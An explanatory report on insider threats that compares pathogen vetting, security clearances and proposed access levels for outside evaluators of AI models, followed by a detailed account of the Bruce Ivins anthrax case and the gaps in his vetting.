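# Trusted insiders who misused their access: Ivins, Snowden, Teixeira and what they imply for access to AI models

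## How graded access and vetting work

The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008, before prosecutors filed charges. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency, copied the agency's secret files in 2012 and 2013 and gave many of them to journalists. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified military documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023.

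All three men received their access through official channels, under what can be called graded access, in which more dangerous material requires stronger protection and more trusted people. An insider is someone who causes harm through such access, whether as an employee, a contractor or an outside partner. AI companies now face a similar problem. Outside researchers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities want deeper access to them, sometimes including the files that make up the model itself, and somebody has to decide whom to trust with what. Biological laboratories and governments have made such decisions for decades.

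### Dangerous pathogens

Two separate systems, biosafety and biosecurity, govern work with dangerous germs in the United States, and people often confuse them. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Working Group on Strengthening the Biosecurity of the United States* (2009) distinguishes them by purpose. Biosafety reduces the chance that a germ infects laboratory staff or escapes by accident, while biosecurity guards against theft, misuse and deliberate release.

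The first system includes four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below. Level 1 (BSL-1) is for organisms that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and it requires no special equipment, according to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the federal office for health emergencies. BSL-2 covers germs of moderate hazard, and BSL-3 covers those that can cause grave illness when inhaled. According to a chart from North Dakota State University, BSL-4 labs occupy a separate building or an isolated zone, and researchers change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out. They work either through sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The manual behind the levels dates from 1984 and remains advisory in its sixth edition, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*.

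Showering before leaving a lab protects the town from germs on a researcher's skin, but it does much less to stop a researcher who intends to steal a sample. Locks and entry controls help prevent both accidental release and theft, but a lab's biosafety level is a poor guide to how carefully the people who work there have been vetted.

Those checks come from the select agent rules. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin whose possession the government regulates because someone could use it as a weapon. The list of select agents had 82 entries in 2009, and it does not correspond closely to the biosafety levels. Laboratories handle many germs at BSL-3 that are not select agents, and BSL-2 is appropriate for some work with select agents.

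In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. The following year Congress told the health department to draw up the first list of select agents and regulate their transfer. At the time of the anthrax letters, these rules still required no check on the people who handled anthrax. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then barred certain "restricted persons" from having select agents, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the rules to every laboratory that possessed or used them. The FBI set up its checks under the 2002 act, according to a later inspection by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

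Today everyone who requests access to a select agent goes through an FBI security risk assessment, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes. The laboratory's responsible official, its point of contact with the regulators, registers the person's name, and the person fills in a form and gives fingerprints. FBI analysts then search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases, but only to determine whether the person falls into a prohibited category. The grounds for prohibition include felony convictions, illegal drug use and past commitment to a mental institution. As of 2009, the FBI repeated the assessment every five years and received notice in between if the person was arrested and fingerprinted.

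The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* counts the mere ability to gain possession of an agent as access. A cleaner who could open the freezer therefore needs approval, while a visitor who could never reach the agent needs an escort.

Some institutions go well beyond a database search. The 2009 working group described "personnel reliability programs" in the Defense and Energy departments, which borrowed the idea from nuclear and chemical weapons work. These programs can include medical and psychological screening, drug tests, credit checks and a duty to report worrying behaviour in oneself and in colleagues. Guidance from the Federal Select Agent Program (2012) extended a milder form of this, a suitability assessment run by the laboratory itself, to everyone with access to Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group, which includes anthrax.

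However good the checks are, theft can be hard to detect. Select agents are mostly living things, and a small sample can be grown into a large quantity. The working group therefore thought them hard to inventory. A custodian (the person who keeps a store of protected material, such as a flask or a file server) can count every vial and still not notice that someone took a drop. Counting is even less useful for digital files, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

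### Security clearances

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. The United States has three levels, and Executive Order 13526 of 2009 ties each to the harm a leak could do. Leaking confidential information could damage national security, leaking secret information could cause "serious damage", and leaking top secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Some intelligence material is also kept in compartments that require further approval.

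An agency or contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, for decades the Standard Form 86, about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and some aspects of mental health. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records, and for the higher levels they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. Adjudicators then decide under thirteen published guidelines, in force since 2017, on matters such as money, foreign influence, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. Few of the guidelines disqualify an applicant automatically. Adjudicators weigh how serious and recent a problem is and what the applicant has done about it. This makes a clearance a more flexible test than the select agent check. The 2009 working group noticed the odd result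 that officials could waive a felony conviction for access to classified information, while the select agent rules had no equivalent waiver for access to a pathogen.

Initial investigations at the high-risk tier took an average of 82 days between April and June 2026, against a target of 45, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. Agencies can let people start work sooner, after a preliminary review of the sources most likely to reveal a problem.

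Under the older system, the government reinvestigated people with a secret clearance every ten years and people with a top secret clearance every five, according to an account of the change that Joint Base San Antonio published in 2021. A person could run into debt or get arrested in year two and, unless someone reported it, keep the clearance until the next review.

The replacement, continuous vetting, uses automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any point while the person remains eligible. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* describes how alerts from these checks are handled. Staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, first decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. If so, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators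 decide whether to help the person fix the problem or to suspend or revoke the clearance.

DCSA retired its periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. For cleared contractors, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended them in April and required a new questionnaire every five years at every clearance level, twice as often as before for holders of a secret clearance. From 1 April DCSA also began to enrol contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that uses stored fingerprints to notify an agency of new arrests. The Performance Accountability Council put enrolment in continuous vetting at 78 per cent of the workforce it is meant to cover, which includes many people in posts without classified access. The Council planned to finish in September 2028. It rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting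 were running late.

Even a complete system of record checks could find only what has been recorded, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan. It would miss a grievance that nobody has written down. Monitoring what a person opens on a classified network requires separate tools.

A clearance also does not entitle its holder to see any particular information. Executive Order 13526 also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means that a cleared person may see only what a present task requires. The official who holds the information is supposed to judge this for each recipient, so an analyst with a top secret clearance who studies submarines has no right to see a file about informants in another country. Need to know can lapse on the day the task ends, even if the person keeps the clearance.

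In an office with paper files, one person has to ask another for the folder, and that person can judge whether the request is justified. On a shared network, access often depends on directory settings instead. If those settings admit every cleared user, the need-to-know test has in effect gone. Administrators raise a further problem, since maintaining the system may allow them to open files they have no need to read.

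### Access to AI models

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which together with the model's architecture determine its output for a given input. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer and without the filters the developer placed around it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets others use the model only through a controlled interface.

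Outside evaluators are people or bodies, independent of the developer, that test a model for dangerous capabilities or faults. They might test, for example, whether an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent. They can have different levels of access to the model, usually called, from least to most, black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what each level allows.

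With black-box access, the evaluator can question the model and read its output. A refusal is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may only have been trained to decline. The developer can help by supplying a version that wasn't trained to refuse, switching off the filters, or showing the "chain of thought", the text in which the model works towards an answer. Even then, the evaluator still has to think of the right question.

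Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator can see the probability the model gave to each possible next word or word fragment, and so can estimate how likely a dangerous answer was without drawing thousands of samples. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on examples the evaluator chooses, can show whether the model has a hidden ability that is easy to bring out. The evaluator may also see some activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer.

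White-box access lets the evaluator read and alter any activation and use gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the internal values changed. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model towards a goal of their own design. With these tools, researchers can look for internal patterns that go with lying, for example, and find behaviour that questions alone never bring out.

Charnock and colleagues combined these depths with the amount of information that the developer shares, and called the results access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3:

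| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information shared |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | The developer's standing instructions to the model; topics excluded from the training data |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Methods of the developer's own tests; measured performance of its safety filters |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; controlled queries of the training data |

They suggested AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or where the decision to release depends on the result. They treated time separately, and it can restrict evaluators more than their level of access does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

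The labels are not yet settled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, adopts the three levels but defines some of them differently. It puts the raw chain of thought at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. More importantly, it includes the weights themselves in AL3, while Charnock and colleagues describe white-box work through an interface, with the weights still on the developer's servers. A researcher who works that way can do nearly everything to the model without holding a copy, so readers can't tell from the label "AL3" whether anyone outside the company has the weights. Unlike a clearance, the levels also include no test of the person, so a developer that wants vetting has to add it.

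### Three kinds of insider

Vetting is mostly meant to catch insiders who intend harm. Ivins (if the Justice Department was right), Snowden and Teixeira all acted deliberately, though Snowden's motive is disputed and he has denied wanting to harm the country. Other insiders are careless. They might leave a sensitive file in an open folder or keep using an account after the project has ended. Sometimes an outsider uses a trusted person's login, and that person has done nothing wrong, or nothing worse than fall for a fake email.

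Hurel and colleagues similarly separate deliberate exploitation from unintentional compromise among AI evaluators, and treat stolen credentials as a route that cuts across other risks. In one of their examples, from August 2025, attackers stole the digital tokens that connected a trusted chatbot to its customers' Salesforce accounts and used them to extract large volumes of data. Background checks on the chatbot's makers would not have stopped the attack, but short-lived accounts and stronger login checks might have. Carelessness calls for training and for systems that make mistakes harder.

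The two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry out or approve a sensitive act together, each understanding the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Unlike the other measures, it does not require anyone to know which kind of insider they are dealing with. The armed forces use it around nuclear weapons. It can stop a lone thief, catch a mistake and block an outsider who has stolen a single login. It fails if the two people conspire or if the second approves without looking. It also takes up two people's time on every occasion, so organisations tend to keep it for a small number of acts.

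## Bruce Ivins: his access to the anthrax and the case against him

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores. Two, postmarked 18 September, went to NBC News and the New York Post. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Investigators never found the letter that apparently reached American Media in Florida, where a photo editor, Robert Stevens, became the first person to die. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five of them died, including two workers at a Washington post office.

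The mailed spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists have found only once in nature, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The sample went to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and all later stocks came directly or indirectly from there. Investigators counted 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones that held the strain before the attacks. Prosecutors closed the case with the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). They inferred from the strain's history that the mailer had got the spores from a laboratory, and they concluded that Ivins, a microbiologist at USAMRIID, had acted alone. He had killed himself in July 2008 while they were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

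### The flask and the people who could reach it

Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines at the institute since 1980. In 1997 he needed a large, uniform stock of spores for tests in which vaccinated animals inhaled measured doses. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew most of it, and Ivins and a technician added 22 smaller batches of their own. They concentrated 164 litres of culture into about one litre, which Ivins named RMR-1029. He kept it in two flasks, later combined into one, among hundreds of others in the walk-in cold room of his laboratory suite, B3 in Building 1425.

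Researchers needed a key card and up-to-date vaccinations to enter the suite, and they had to shower on the way out. These were mostly health precautions. David Franz, who commanded the institute in the 1990s, said in a radio report carried by WUWF (2008) that most of his scientists had secret clearances, mainly so they could read classified documents. They did not need a clearance to work with the germs.

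Colleagues told investigators that nobody legitimately used RMR-1029 without Ivins's knowledge and permission. That was only an understanding among colleagues, and it would not have stopped a thief who was already in the cold-room. Neither of Ivins's two technicians could describe the flask, so in practice only Ivins, its custodian, knew how much it held. One technician believed the Dugway spores had run out, and the other believed she was making more to add to them. According to the Department of Justice, both were wrong, since nobody added anything to RMR-1029 after October 1997.

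Fourteen people, including Ivins, had access to the suite in September and October 2001. Over the whole period since Ivins made the stock, 131 people had access to the suites in Building 1425 and 246 to those in Building 1412, where colleagues ran the animal tests and tubes of RMR-1029 sometimes stayed overnight. Some people appear in both counts. Adding the 42 people who entered an outside laboratory that held the spores gives 419, the maximum number of people the FBI says it eliminated as suspects.

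Which of these pools matters depends on when the theft happened. Investigators favoured the small one because the letters mentioned the attacks of 11 September and because the second batch of powder was much cleaner than the first, as if someone had improved it between mailings. But a person who took a few drops in 1999 could have grown them later in any laboratory with the right equipment. The records were poorer for an earlier theft. Door records began only in August 1998, ten months after Ivins made the stock, so agents had to rely on notebooks, publications, vaccination lists and people's memories for the period before that.

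*Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) describes two unpublished security reviews from 2002, one by Sandia National Laboratories and the other by Army auditors. Sandia's team found that the Fort Detrick personnel database omitted 213 of the institute's employees and still listed 80 who had left. The team also found that a test tube of Ivins's spores had sat for weeks in a refrigerator in a second building, and that no rules governed moving specimens between buildings.

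Some anthrax spores had escaped from the suites. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Leaks Blamed on Lax Safety Habits* described contamination in a corridor, an office and a changing room at the institute. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, said that anyone who could enter a contaminated area had access to the germ. Those people would not all have been on the access lists for the suites.

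### The late nights

Ivins swiped a card each time he entered or left the suite, and the rules let him work there alone. The Department of Justice used the card records to add up his time in Suite B3 on evenings and weekends in 2001:

| Period in 2001 | Evening and weekend time in the suite |
|---|---|
| January to July (total) | 8 h 48 min |
| August | 11 h 15 min |
| September | 31 h 28 min |
| October | 16 h 13 min |
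| November | 6 h 20 min |
| December | 3 h 4 min |

From January to July he had averaged about an hour and a quarter a month, so the September figure is roughly 25 times that average. The timing is also suggestive, because he spent more than two hours in the suite on each of the three nights before the first mailing window opened on 17 September. He then stayed away in the evenings until the 25th. Before the second window opened on 6 October, he went in on eight consecutive nights and stayed between three and almost four hours on each of the last three.

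The institute's door records contained all of this at the time. It is unclear whether anyone there looked at them before the FBI did, and nothing in the published case suggests that anyone there asked about a late entry. In the interviews described in *The Anthrax Files* (Rockwood, 2011), a guide to the case documents for the television programme Frontline, FBI agents first raised the late hours on 31 March 2005, three and a half years after the mailings.

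A monthly review might have helped a little. At the end of August, a supervisor would have seen 11 hours instead of the usual one or two, which is odd but not very alarming for a scientist with animals to check. The September total would have stood out, but by then the first letters had already been mailed. Preventing the first mailing would have required somebody to question him about August and doubt his answer, or a rule against working alone.

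### Why the stock records could not help

Ivins kept a log of what left the flask, with dates, recipients and quantities. When investigators compared it with laboratory notebooks, they found that he had left out 14 withdrawals made before the mailings, some for his own work and some for other researchers. He had also made a 100-millilitre arithmetic error. The investigators estimated that the log did not account for about 220 millilitres, more than a fifth of the original litre.

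Investigators thought that the mailer had grown new spores from RMR-1029, so the quantity of anthrax taken could have been tiny, even though one expert told the FBI that each letter would have required about 100 millilitres. The National Research Council's *Comparison of the Material in the Letters with Samples in the FBI Repository*, a chapter of its 2011 review of the FBI's science, put the concentration of RMR-1029 at about 30 billion spores per millilitre. A drop of a twentieth of a millilitre would have contained about 1.5 billion spores, far more than anyone needs to start a culture.

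So the missing 220 millilitres is weak evidence of theft, since careless bookkeeping explains it just as well. A log that balanced perfectly wouldn't have ruled out theft either. According to Gordon and Engelberg, Sandia's team concluded in 2002 that a malevolent worker could grow more of a germ or otherwise conceal the removal of a small amount. Accurate records could not have secured the flask, but they would still have been worth having, if only to show who had received the spores.

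Growing and drying anthrax spores is much harder to hide than stealing them. ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* reported a National Research Council committee's estimate that growing enough spores for the powder in the letters would have taken 400 to 1,200 culture plates, or between a few quarts and 14 gallons of liquid. The grower would also have had to purify and dry the spores. Treaties forbid drying anthrax, according to the Department, so a colleague who saw it would have had good reason to report it. Someone working alone at night ran much less risk of being seen.

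### A laboratory where nobody worked alone

In May and June 2001, Ivins sent some of the spores to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, which the summary does not name. In a 2011 court filing, government lawyers identified the outside recipient as the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio, according to ProPublica's *Justice Department Retracts Court Filings That Undercut FBI’s Anthrax Case*.

According to the Department of Justice, between the spores' arrival and the second mailing, 42 people entered the room that held them, and fewer than 20 of those people had the skill to work with anthrax. Researchers worked side by side during the day, and none was ever alone. Employees stayed late on only four nights, all in June, with a different pair each night. Clients paid for every minute, so the laboratory had to account for its employees' time.

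Investigators could check people's movements years later because of billing and ordinary working habits, not because of better vetting or a security rule. The investigators found that 37 of the 42 had worked full shifts on both 17 and 18 September, which ruled out a 16-hour round trip to New Jersey. The Army's auditors found that contractor laboratories such as Battelle had limited regulation and did not screen the people who worked with anthrax.

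The comparison comes from prosecutors who wanted to show that the letters could not have originated there, and nobody tested it in court. Working in pairs does not prevent every theft, since someone could steal a drop with a colleague at the next bench and grow more anthrax from it elsewhere. But it does make it difficult to produce the powder in the laboratory, which takes hours and a good deal of equipment.

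### How strong was the genetic match?

The link between the letters and Ivins's flask, RMR-1029, began by accident, when a technician left spores from the letters to grow for longer than usual and a few colonies came out with a different texture and colour. Scientists traced the differences to mutations and developed tests for four of them. Meanwhile, the FBI was gathering samples of Ames anthrax from the laboratories that held the strain. It sent its first demands in February 2002, before the tests existed, and eventually had 1,070 samples to compare with the letters. Eight contained all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to RMR-1029.

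Most laboratory stocks start from a single colony and are genetically uniform, but the flask RMR-1029 combined dozens of separately grown batches, so it could contain several rare variants at once. If the anthrax in the letters contained the same variants, that would suggest it was derived from the flask.

In February 2011 the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, published a review of the work that the FBI had requested. It agreed that the mailed spores were of the Ames strain and that the results were consistent with an origin in RMR-1029. But it found that prosecutors had overstated the link, and that the spores' origin could not be established from the science alone. One reason was that the same mutations might have arisen independently in another stock, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. This is a serious objection because growing anthrax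 in bulk tends to favour certain mutants wherever it is done.

The collection of samples also had weaknesses. The FBI's instructions did not say how many colonies a laboratory should include in a sample, so a rare variant could easily have been left out. Each laboratory sent samples in duplicate, but the FBI tested only one of each pair. Eleven of the 1,070 samples yielded no usable result. The samples were also not independent, because every stock descended from bacteria taken from the same cow, often through the same few laboratories. The eight matches in 1,070 therefore cannot be used to calculate the odds of a coincidence.

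The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a second review, *Anthrax* (2014). The review found that the genetic tests were generally sound but that the FBI had no overall framework for validating them. As a result, its four contractors each developed tests differently, and one skipped verification, a key step. The FBI accepted a recommendation to create such a framework for future cases, according to Amstat News' *GAO to FBI*.

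Neither review cleared Ivins, and the question of his guilt was outside the committee's terms of reference. In its reply, which Rockwood quoted, the FBI said that science alone rarely solves a case and that it had relied on the investigation as a whole. That is a fair answer, but it makes the rest of the evidence more important. Committee members thought newer methods might strengthen the match or point to someone else, but ProPublica reported in 2011 that federal investigators were not interested in further tests.

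### The rest of the case

Much of the remaining evidence concerned Ivins's habits. The mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, was near an office of a college sorority that he admitted he had been obsessed with for decades. He used to drive long distances to post packages under false names. The envelopes came from a batch sold in Maryland and Virginia, including at post offices around his home town. Prosecutors also relied on his psychiatric history, and argued that he feared for his vaccine research and stood to benefit from an anthrax scare. But his former supervisor, Gerard Andrews, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had already approved a year's funding for Ivins's new vaccine and planned to spend more than $15 million over five years.

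The late hours are stronger evidence than any of this, but they too are disputed. Journalists from Frontline, ProPublica and the McClatchy newspapers found that Ivins often worked late in other laboratories and offices at Fort Detrick, and colleagues said he was running animal experiments at the time. *The FBI Responds To “The Anthrax Files”* (Wiser and Detzel, 2011) reports both these findings and the FBI's reply that the relevant hours were those he spent alone in the suite where the spores were. The FBI's argument is stronger, because a habit of working late elsewhere does not explain why his hours in one suite rose so sharply. Ivins's notebooks mentioned checking mice on five of the nights before the second mailing, but prosecutors said this should have taken only a short time, and that he had recorded no work for the three nights before each mailing window. Ivins said he went in to escape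 a difficult home life and, at another point, a security guard who bothered him.

The evidence doesn't settle whether he could have made the powder in those hours. Henry Heine, a former colleague, estimated that it would have taken 30 to 50 weeks of continuous work without a fermenter, the vessel used to grow bacteria in bulk. Andrews said that the suite's fermenter was out of order with its motor removed, while the lead prosecutor, Rachel Lieber, said that the suite had one big enough to do the job quickly. The National Research Council found no scientific basis for a precise estimate and gave a range from two or three days to several months, which leaves the prosecutors' timetable possible. It also could not reach a firm conclusion about the skill required, which weakens their argument that very few people could have made the spores.

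The Justice Department took both sides of the dispute over drying. In July 2011 its civil lawyers, defending the Army against a lawsuit by Stevens's family, told a court that the laboratory lacked the specialised containment equipment needed to dry the powder. Within days the Department withdrew the statement as inaccurate, pointing to a freeze-dryer that Ivins had ordered and that stood in a nearby suite. Stephen Little, a technician at the institute, had testified that the machine was the size of a refrigerator and that there was "no way" Ivins could have moved it into his own suite, ProPublica reported. Prosecutors also identified a smaller drying device, called a Speed Vac, that he might have used.

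Ivins weakened his own position by telling agents in January 2002 that he had no training in making powders, when he had taken a two-day course on freeze-drying in 1996 and shown colleagues how to use the machine. But FBI searches years later found no trace of the attack powder in the suite or on the drying equipment, and no anthrax spores in his home or cars. Lieber answered that staff had cleaned the laboratory equipment many times by then. Her explanation is reasonable, but the case still lacks physical evidence that he made the powder.

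Prosecutors also accused Ivins of hiding the match. In April 2002 he gave the FBI samples, supposedly from RMR-1029, that contained none of the four mutations. Lieber called this "the ultimate act of deception", according to ProPublica's *Did Ivins Give the FBI a Fake Sample of His Own Anthrax*. The journalists found at least three other samples of his that did contain the mutations, including one that he had made available after April. They also found a December 2001 email in which he offered his stocks for testing. The FBI replied that he had handed over the incriminating samples before he understood the danger, or that agents had seized them later. Emails and notebooks that Wiser and Detzel described indicate that he helped a colleague collect a sample for the FBI in 2004, which fits poorly with the claim that agents seized the later samples.

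People who knew the evidence well disagreed about whether it was enough to convict Ivins. Lieber said a jury would have convicted him on the evidence as a whole. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work helped link the letters to his flask, said she would have voted to acquit. Prosecutors could show that Ivins had the opportunity and behaved suspiciously, but not that he had dried the spores, written the letters or driven to Princeton.

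### The wrong man

Before Ivins, the FBI pursued another scientist from the institute, Steven Hatfill, who had worked there from 1997 to 1999. Eight people gave his name to agents in the first four months of the investigation. He had boasted that he could weaponise anthrax and had commissioned a report on sending it by post. He had also filled prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax shortly before each mailing. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called him a "person of interest".

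There were innocent explanations for the evidence against Hatfill. He had a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and people in biodefence often wrote scenarios about attacks by post. Investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the storage area while RMR-1029 was there. The government paid him $5.8 million.

Agents first assumed that anyone who could enter the institute's containment laboratories could reach the Ames strain. This left them with far too many suspects, so they focused on who seemed odd, who had a grudge and whom colleagues distrusted. Hatfill fitted that description well. Prosecutors later used some of the same kinds of evidence against Ivins, which is one reason to give his strange behaviour less weight than the genetic results and the door records.

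### If Ivins was innocent

If Ivins did not send the letters but the spores did come from his flask, then someone else with access took them without leaving a trace in the stock records, and nobody has identified that insider. The argument about theft and regrowth would apply equally to that person. The case for preventing people from working alone would also apply if the thief made the powder in the institute's laboratories.

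If the spores came from another source, the attacks reveal much less about security at Fort Detrick. The faults that Sandia and the Army's auditors found would still be there, since neither review depended on who mailed the letters. But there would be no reason to think that reading the door log could have prevented the attacks, because Ivins's long nights would have been innocent and a supervisor who questioned them would have found nothing.

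Better controls would also have protected Ivins. Nobody could vouch for what he did in the suite, and he could not show from his log where all of the spores had gone. At Battelle, employees under suspicion had colleagues and time sheets to support them.

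## What the vetting of Ivins missed

Bruce Ivins talked to psychiatrists and counsellors, on and off, for thirty years, but very little of what he told them reached the people who let him work with anthrax. Most of what the public knows about this comes from the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of nine who read his sealed psychiatric records after his death. Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorised the review in July 2009 at the Justice Department's request. According to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011), Lamberth wanted advice on defending the country from attacks like the anthrax mailings and "a better understanding of Dr. Ivins himself". Gregory Saathoff, a University of Virginia psychiatrist, chaired the panel, which published a redacted report in March 2011.

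The panel concluded that Ivins should have lost his security clearance because of his psychiatric history, and that the attacks "could have been anticipated—and prevented" (quoted in CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN*, 2011). The claim about prevention holds only if he sent the letters, which no court decided. Much of the finding about his clearance stands whether or not he was guilty, because it concerns forms, medical records and the failure to make phone calls.

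### How he got and kept his access

Officials made few formal decisions about Ivins. The dates below come mainly from CBS News' *Panel* (an Associated Press report on the findings) and the case documents that Rockwood collected.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1980 | USAMRIID hires Ivins; the federal Office of Personnel Management runs its background checks at the time |
| September 2004 | The Army grants him a security clearance |
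| Spring 2005 | He leaves the containment suites for several months after an accusatory FBI interview |
| November 2007 | The Army revokes his access to the Ames strain after the FBI searches his house |
| March 2008 | The Army suspends his access to all laboratories after he fails to report an accident at once |
| July 2008 | Police remove him from work, and he enters psychiatric care against his will |

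An Army spokesperson said that periodic reinvestigations did not become compulsory until 2009. For most of the 27 years Ivins worked with anthrax, the main regular check on his mental health was therefore a yearly medical form on which he was supposed to disclose his own history.

The panel may have been wrong to say that losing his clearance "would have prevented him from having access to anthrax". The institute's scientists did not need a clearance to handle germs, according to its former commander, David Franz. If that was so before 2001, refusing Ivins a clearance might have kept some documents from him but still let him into the cold room. A finding serious enough to deny him a clearance might well have reached his commander, who could then have barred him from the laboratory, but that would have taken a further decision.

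### What people knew before September 2001

Ivins was seeking psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, according to The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). About a year before the institute hired him, he showed one psychiatrist what the panel considered a dangerous side, and he later gave her name on his disclosure forms. CBS News reported that background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records. When the anthrax letters arrived in 2001, the psychiatrist who had treated him in the late 1970s immediately wondered whether he was behind them, though she had not seen him for two decades.

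This warning looks like the easiest to have caught, since Ivins had told investigators whom to ask. It is less clear how alarming the answer would have been, because the panel blacked out much of what he told his psychiatrists, and the suspicion of 2001 became public only after the FBI had named him.

Ivins's crimes were better hidden. When he was a student, a member of the sorority Kappa Kappa Gamma turned him down for a date, and he resented the whole sorority for decades. He broke into its houses at the University of North Carolina and West Virginia University and stole secret ritual documents. He also stole a laboratory notebook from Nancy Haigwood, a fellow researcher who belonged to the sorority, and later vandalised her car and spray-painted the sorority's initials near her house. He admitted all this to prosecutors in January 2008. *The anthrax killings* (Los Angeles Times, 2011)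 reports that as a student in Cincinnati he also carried a loaded gun around campus and fired it inside empty buildings.

Nobody had caught Ivins for the burglaries, so a search of police records in 1980 or 2000 would not have revealed them. Haigwood and others could have described some odd behaviour, but an investigator would have had to find them and ask.

The Army had some clues of its own. Ivins left nearly all of his psychiatric history off the annual forms, but on one from 1987 he put question marks beside "Memory Change", "Trouble with Decisions" and "Hallucinations", according to Newser's *Report Blames Army for Ivins' Anthrax Attacks* (2011), which summarised the Los Angeles Times. CIDRAP reported that the Army did not pursue the questions his disclosures raised and made no effort to interview any of the psychologists or counsellors who saw him. The question marks were ambiguous,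 but because Ivins worked with anthrax, somebody should have asked him whether he was hallucinating.

*Mar. 25, - Mar. 31, 2012 Discussions*, a page of Lake's blog on the case (Lake, 2012), transcribes the panel's findings on why the people vetting Ivins learned so little. Ivins made "critical omissions" in his answers. Investigators did not question the inconsistencies, request available records, or go back to clinicians who had replied incompletely. The clinicians did not report significant things that they knew or could have found in a therapist's notes. The panel did not blame privacy law, because Ivins had signed several waivers, but it thought some of his doctors may have believed the law stopped them from speaking.

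The most urgent warning came in July 2000, fourteen months before the first letters. According to a Daily Beast account linked to David Willman's book *The Mirage Man*, a counsellor treating Ivins tried to get help. His psychiatrist was on vacation, so she called the covering doctor, who telephoned Ivins. She called the Frederick police, and an officer told her it sounded as if no crime had been committed. A lawyer for her practice said much the same. The next day she reached a psychiatrist who had once treated Ivins and who called him the "scariest" patient he had ever had.

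None of those calls went to the Army. The panel found that many of the clinicians who treated Ivins before 2001 did not know he had a security clearance and would have advised against it if asked. A clinician who doesn't know about a patient's clearance has little reason to think of contacting the employer. The police are the obvious choice, but they need evidence of a crime before they can act.

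Ivins also confided in friends. In April 2000 he wrote to one that he sometimes felt he was sitting at his desk and also watching himself from a few feet away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008). The New York Sun's *Despite Demons, Ivins Stayed At High-Security Lab* reported that in another email, in July, he wrote that his psychiatrist and counsellor now suspected a "Paranoid Personality Disorder". One co-worker called him a "manic basket case" and another remembered him weeping at his desk, but the newspaper gave no dates, so these accounts may describe the years when he was under investigation.

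W. Russell Byrne, who supervised Ivins from 1998 to 2000, told reporters that the FBI had "the wrong guy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clashing portraits of anthrax suspect*. Byrne evidently saw no danger that he could have reported. Saathoff said that Ivins had hidden his obsessions from friends and family.

### What emerged after the attacks

Much of the most frightening evidence about Ivins dates from his last months, so a vetting officer in August 2001 would have had a much thinner file than the one the panel read in 2009. His friends said he was a frail man who collapsed under the strain of the investigation. That may well explain his final breakdown, but it cannot explain the burglaries or the alarm of July 2000, which came before the investigation.

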